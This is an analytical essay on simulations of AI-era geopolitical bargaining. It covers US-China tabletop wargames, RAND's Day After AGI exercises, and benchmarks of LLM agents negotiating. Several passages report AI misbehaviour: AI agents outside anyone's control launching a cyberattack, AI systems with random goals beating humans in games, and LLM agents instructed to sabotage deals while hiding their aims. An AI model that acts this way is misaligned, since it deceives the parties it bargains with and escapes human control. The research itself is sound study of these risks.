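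China's cyber power then grew until China threatened to win the game. The American team privately told Alphabet that it would ignore a breach of the agreement so that Alphabet could develop cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly started work towards human-level AI. An American player had about two minutes to respond and did nothing. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States replied with nuclear weapons.

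Most theories of bargaining would ignore the missing line as an accident, but real negotiators also sign long texts under pressure. The private permission to Alphabet is easy to overlook too. A government can keep its own promise on paper while letting a company break it, so inspections that cover only government projects would miss the breach.

These games can't show how often such things would happen. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the project validates growing alarm about runaway competition. The same three people designed and facilitated the game, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results. According to one player, the rules let one team win or everyone lose, but didn't let all the teams win together. This makes cheating more attractive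 than it would be for governments that could share the gains.

No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many players worried about AI safety in their own lives. This may be the most troubling observation in the set, but the players had spent hours trying to win and had an obvious reason to finish the game.

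The game also provides little evidence about weaker parties. In early tests, teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate those who did had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome, so the designers left them out. The game therefore did not test how much influence a group of middle-sized states could gain by withholding minerals, sites or data. Chip factories did affect play. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over its leading chip factories, which slowed the American companies but did not stop them.

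### Officials with nobody across the table

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises called Day After AGI. They simulate crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format in which 10 to 16 people with relevant careers play the US president's senior security advisers and advise the president on how to respond.

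*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. The players could offer the company support such as investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified government data. They could also recommend measures against China or an understanding with it, but nobody played China, so no agreement with it could be reached or break down.

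The exercise instead shows a government working out what it wants before it negotiates. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding. Roussel and colleagues' model of a race also depends on how each state compares a rival's victory with a catastrophe, but it gives each state one fixed answer. In these exercises, people in the same room with the same briefing disagreed about that comparison.

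In the four runs that Smith and colleagues report, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the players learn only later that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. Until then, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A pact on AI could face the same problem, because threats to retaliate deter cheating only if the victim can tell who cheated, and an attack by a runaway system might look like a breach by the other side.

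RAND has continued the series with *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations in all. Even hundreds of simulations would not produce a forecast, because RAND chooses the crises. Girven, a member of the team, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

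### When China asks for the pause

The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A proposes an American and Chinese pause, also runs tabletop games. Players represent governments, leading AI companies, Europe and people who work on AI safety. One player acts as the AI systems, whose goals are drawn at random and may or may not match what people want.

A player in two of these games has published an account of them. In the first game, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects it to be in reality. It proposed a pause, China accepted, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government and wanted to avoid both a catastrophe and American dominance. It did not get a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

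The player concluded that China has much less leverage than the United States when China is the one seeking a pause. The United States had more compute and more influence over other countries. Without a deal, it would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI, so China had reason to accept almost any offer that gave it a share of the future. When the Americans proposed the pause, China could not get Brazil, an economic partner, to support a counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. China had nothing to offer when it proposed the pause itself, because the United States was ahead and did not share its fears.

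This is one person's account of two games. In the first, the side with the most compute was worried and wanted the pause, while in the second, the side that wanted the pause had less compute and the compute leader was unworried. The games therefore don't show whether a worried China could get a pause from an equally worried United States. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of the organisers thought China should have pushed harder for a deal early on. The account doesn't mention rare earths, which helped China get American tariffs cut in 2025. They might have been less useful here, since a leader that expects to win within months can put up with shortages.

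In the second game, missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan's factories then became far more important, because a month of their output was now a much larger share of the world's remaining supply. The player noted that a new type of AI that needed different chips could have the same effect without a war. A state that hosts chip factories might therefore gain leverage suddenly, and a deal it had signed earlier would then seem to give it too little.

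The hosts were also publicly advocating such a pause by July 2026, Semafor reported. That is no reason to dismiss the games, but the first one succeeded mainly because it assumed from the start that the American government wanted a pause and was good at getting one.

### AI agents at a table with scores

Some companies already let AI agents bargain for them. Walmart, for instance, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Researchers can test such agents in games where every deal has a score, so they know who gained and whether a better deal was available.

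*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties, played by AI agents, discuss a project such as an airport and must choose one option on each of five issues, which gives 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a secret minimum total. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the company that proposes the project and the ministry that funds it. Only about 55 of the 720 deals do. The agents talk for 24 rounds before the company makes a final proposal.

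GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, reached a successful deal in 81 per cent of games when given the best instructions the researchers found. The rate fell when some agents had different instructions.

| Instructions to the agents | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| All six should compromise | 81% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project should be greedy | 65% |
| One party should try to prevent a deal | 63% |
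| One party should prevent a deal by isolating a named victim | 58% |
| One party that wants limits on the project should be greedy | 57% |
| The company that makes the final proposal should be greedy | 27% |

A greedy proposer did more damage than a saboteur, because no deal could go ahead without the proposer. When a greedy agent did get a deal, the others sometimes gave it more than they needed to. The saboteur with a named victim could ally with the company and the ministry, and the victim then got a worse deal.

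The same GPT-4 agents succeeded in 15 to 81 per cent of games, depending on which of six versions of the instructions for working through a move they were given. Asking them to list several candidate deals before choosing one made them do worse, because they picked the deals that scored best for themselves. Far better models now exist, so these percentages are out of date, but the effect of the instructions is still worth knowing.

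### Knowing who the saboteur is

In that game, the parties met only once. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026), Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues had the same five agents meet for 20 different negotiations in a row. Each covered five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent preferred no deal and had to hide this behind plausible objections. Every game had at least one deal that the four honest agents could all accept.

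The voting rule lets a deal pass with one refusal. If the saboteur always votes no, it uses up that refusal, and the deal passes only if all four honest agents accept it. Some of them had instructions to bargain hard and hold out for more than their minimum.

After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and they carried only these scores into the next game. Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of producing the scores: a formula that counts good and bad behaviour, a fixed list of criteria, and the agent's own judgement. In the setting with two hard bargainers, agents using each method gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth game.

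But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Agreement rose clearly only when the agents also got instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table compares the agents that used their own judgement with the other groups. Each figure covers 200 games.

| What the agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
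|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Their own scores | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Their own scores and instructions | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Random scores and instructions | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Equal scores for all and instructions | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |

The largest gain was 23 points, from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent. Random scores did not produce a reliable gain, so the agents needed both real information and instructions for using it. To separate the two, Sarker and colleagues also gave some Grok agents the scores that other Grok agents had formed without instructions. With one hard bargainer, adding the instructions to these scores raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the agents already had enough information to agree more often.

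Their private reasoning suggests why they failed to use it. One agent trusted the party that made an offer but still voted no, because it thought the others might give more if it waited. Another expected the saboteur to refuse and concluded that the deal would fail whatever it did, although its vote could have been decisive. Members of real committees can make the second mistake too. A chair who suspects that one member will never agree could point out that everyone else's vote now counts.

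Even the best result in the table left nearly a third of games without a deal, and the gains differed widely between the two models. Gemini identified the saboteur most accurately but benefited less. Both were small, fast versions of their makers' models, and two other small models, from DeepSeek and OpenAI, reached deals in about 95 per cent of games without any trust scores. A high rate of agreement can mean that an agent is agreeing too easily, against its client's interests. When OpenAI's model ran without step-by-step reasoning, it reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of games, but about two-thirds of all games ended in a deal that left some party below its minimum.

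### Binding deals made one after another

Real talks often produce a series of small deals instead of one vote on a package. Benac, Ma and colleagues built games of this kind after interviewing humanitarian negotiators (*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, 2026). Most of the games have ten players and 15 goals, and some players want goals that others want to prevent. On each turn, one player offers another a deal in which either or both commit to certain actions. Nobody can take a commitment back, and payoffs depend only on the commitments in force at the end.

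The players in these games were conventional computer programs, not language models, and each knew the others' preferences. The hard part was judging what a half-finished set of commitments was worth, and Benac and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. A short-sighted program counted only what it would get if the talks ended at once. A cautious program assumed that the goals it favored would be met anyway, so it looked mainly at the harm a deal could do. A worried program assumed that others would carry out harmful threats when they had reason to, so it tried to secure progress early.

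The table shows how much the players gained in total, compared with each acting alone, when their interests conflicted strongly. The last row comes from five games based on the position papers of a climate negotiation exercise.

| Kind of game | Short-sighted | Cautious | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals bring a mix of gains and losses | 14 | −14 | −34 |
| Goals mostly bring gains | 47 | −261 | 54 |
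| Goals mostly bring losses | 6 | 12 | −186 |
| Mostly losses, with deals that look good but are traps | −13 | 12 | −197 |
| Climate exercise | 19 | −83 | 27 |

No program did best everywhere, and many did worse than if nobody had negotiated. Two programs that learned from experience also lost about 45 points each in games with a mix of gains and losses. The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain, especially the largest, which has a standard error of 240. Losses can happen when two players bind themselves to something that harms the other eight, or when a player makes an early sacrifice that nobody repays.

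This is a warning to governments about building an AI agreement out of many two-party deals. A deal to supply chips to one state can look good to both sides and still make a wider agreement harder, as the American health deals may do to the pandemic talks in Geneva. Whether it does depends on what happens later, and the programs made mistakes when they assumed the wrong thing about what would happen.

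### What the other side doesn't know

In real talks, negotiators rarely know everyone's preferences fully. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied private information in 9,840 negotiations between two AI agents. A buyer who knew how much it could sell bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. Liang and Xu used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with the game's rational solution.

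The agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, before counting losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the rational solution, and the delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible surplus. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

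When both agents came from the same company, the buyer got 40 per cent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A more capable model did not always get more. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' models. Capability helped a little within one company's range. When a weaker OpenAI model replaced a stronger one as the buyer, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent.

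The discount factors in the agents' instructions, which stated how patient each side was, mattered far more than the choice of AI model. They accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment produced, which fits Rubinstein's bargaining model. But a government or company can write any discount factor into its agent's instructions, so a poor state that needs a deal quickly could send an agent that bargains as if it could wait.

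The trick may work less well in a real negotiation. Both agents in the experiment knew both discount factors and had no reason to doubt them, but a real counterpart would know that anyone can claim to be patient. The poor state would also lose value in each extra round if the other side held out. If both sides gave their agents the same instructions, the delays could grow until there was little left to divide.

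Liang and Xu's agents bargained in pairs over ordinary goods, so the results don't show what share of a computing cluster a ministry would get. The results do show that the choice of model and a few lines of instructions can change the outcome more than many real advantages would. A ministry planning to negotiate through an agent would learn more from rehearsing with its own model and instructions, against several possible opponents, than from any published ranking. It should also have someone check that every deal meets the ministry's minimum before the agent can sign.
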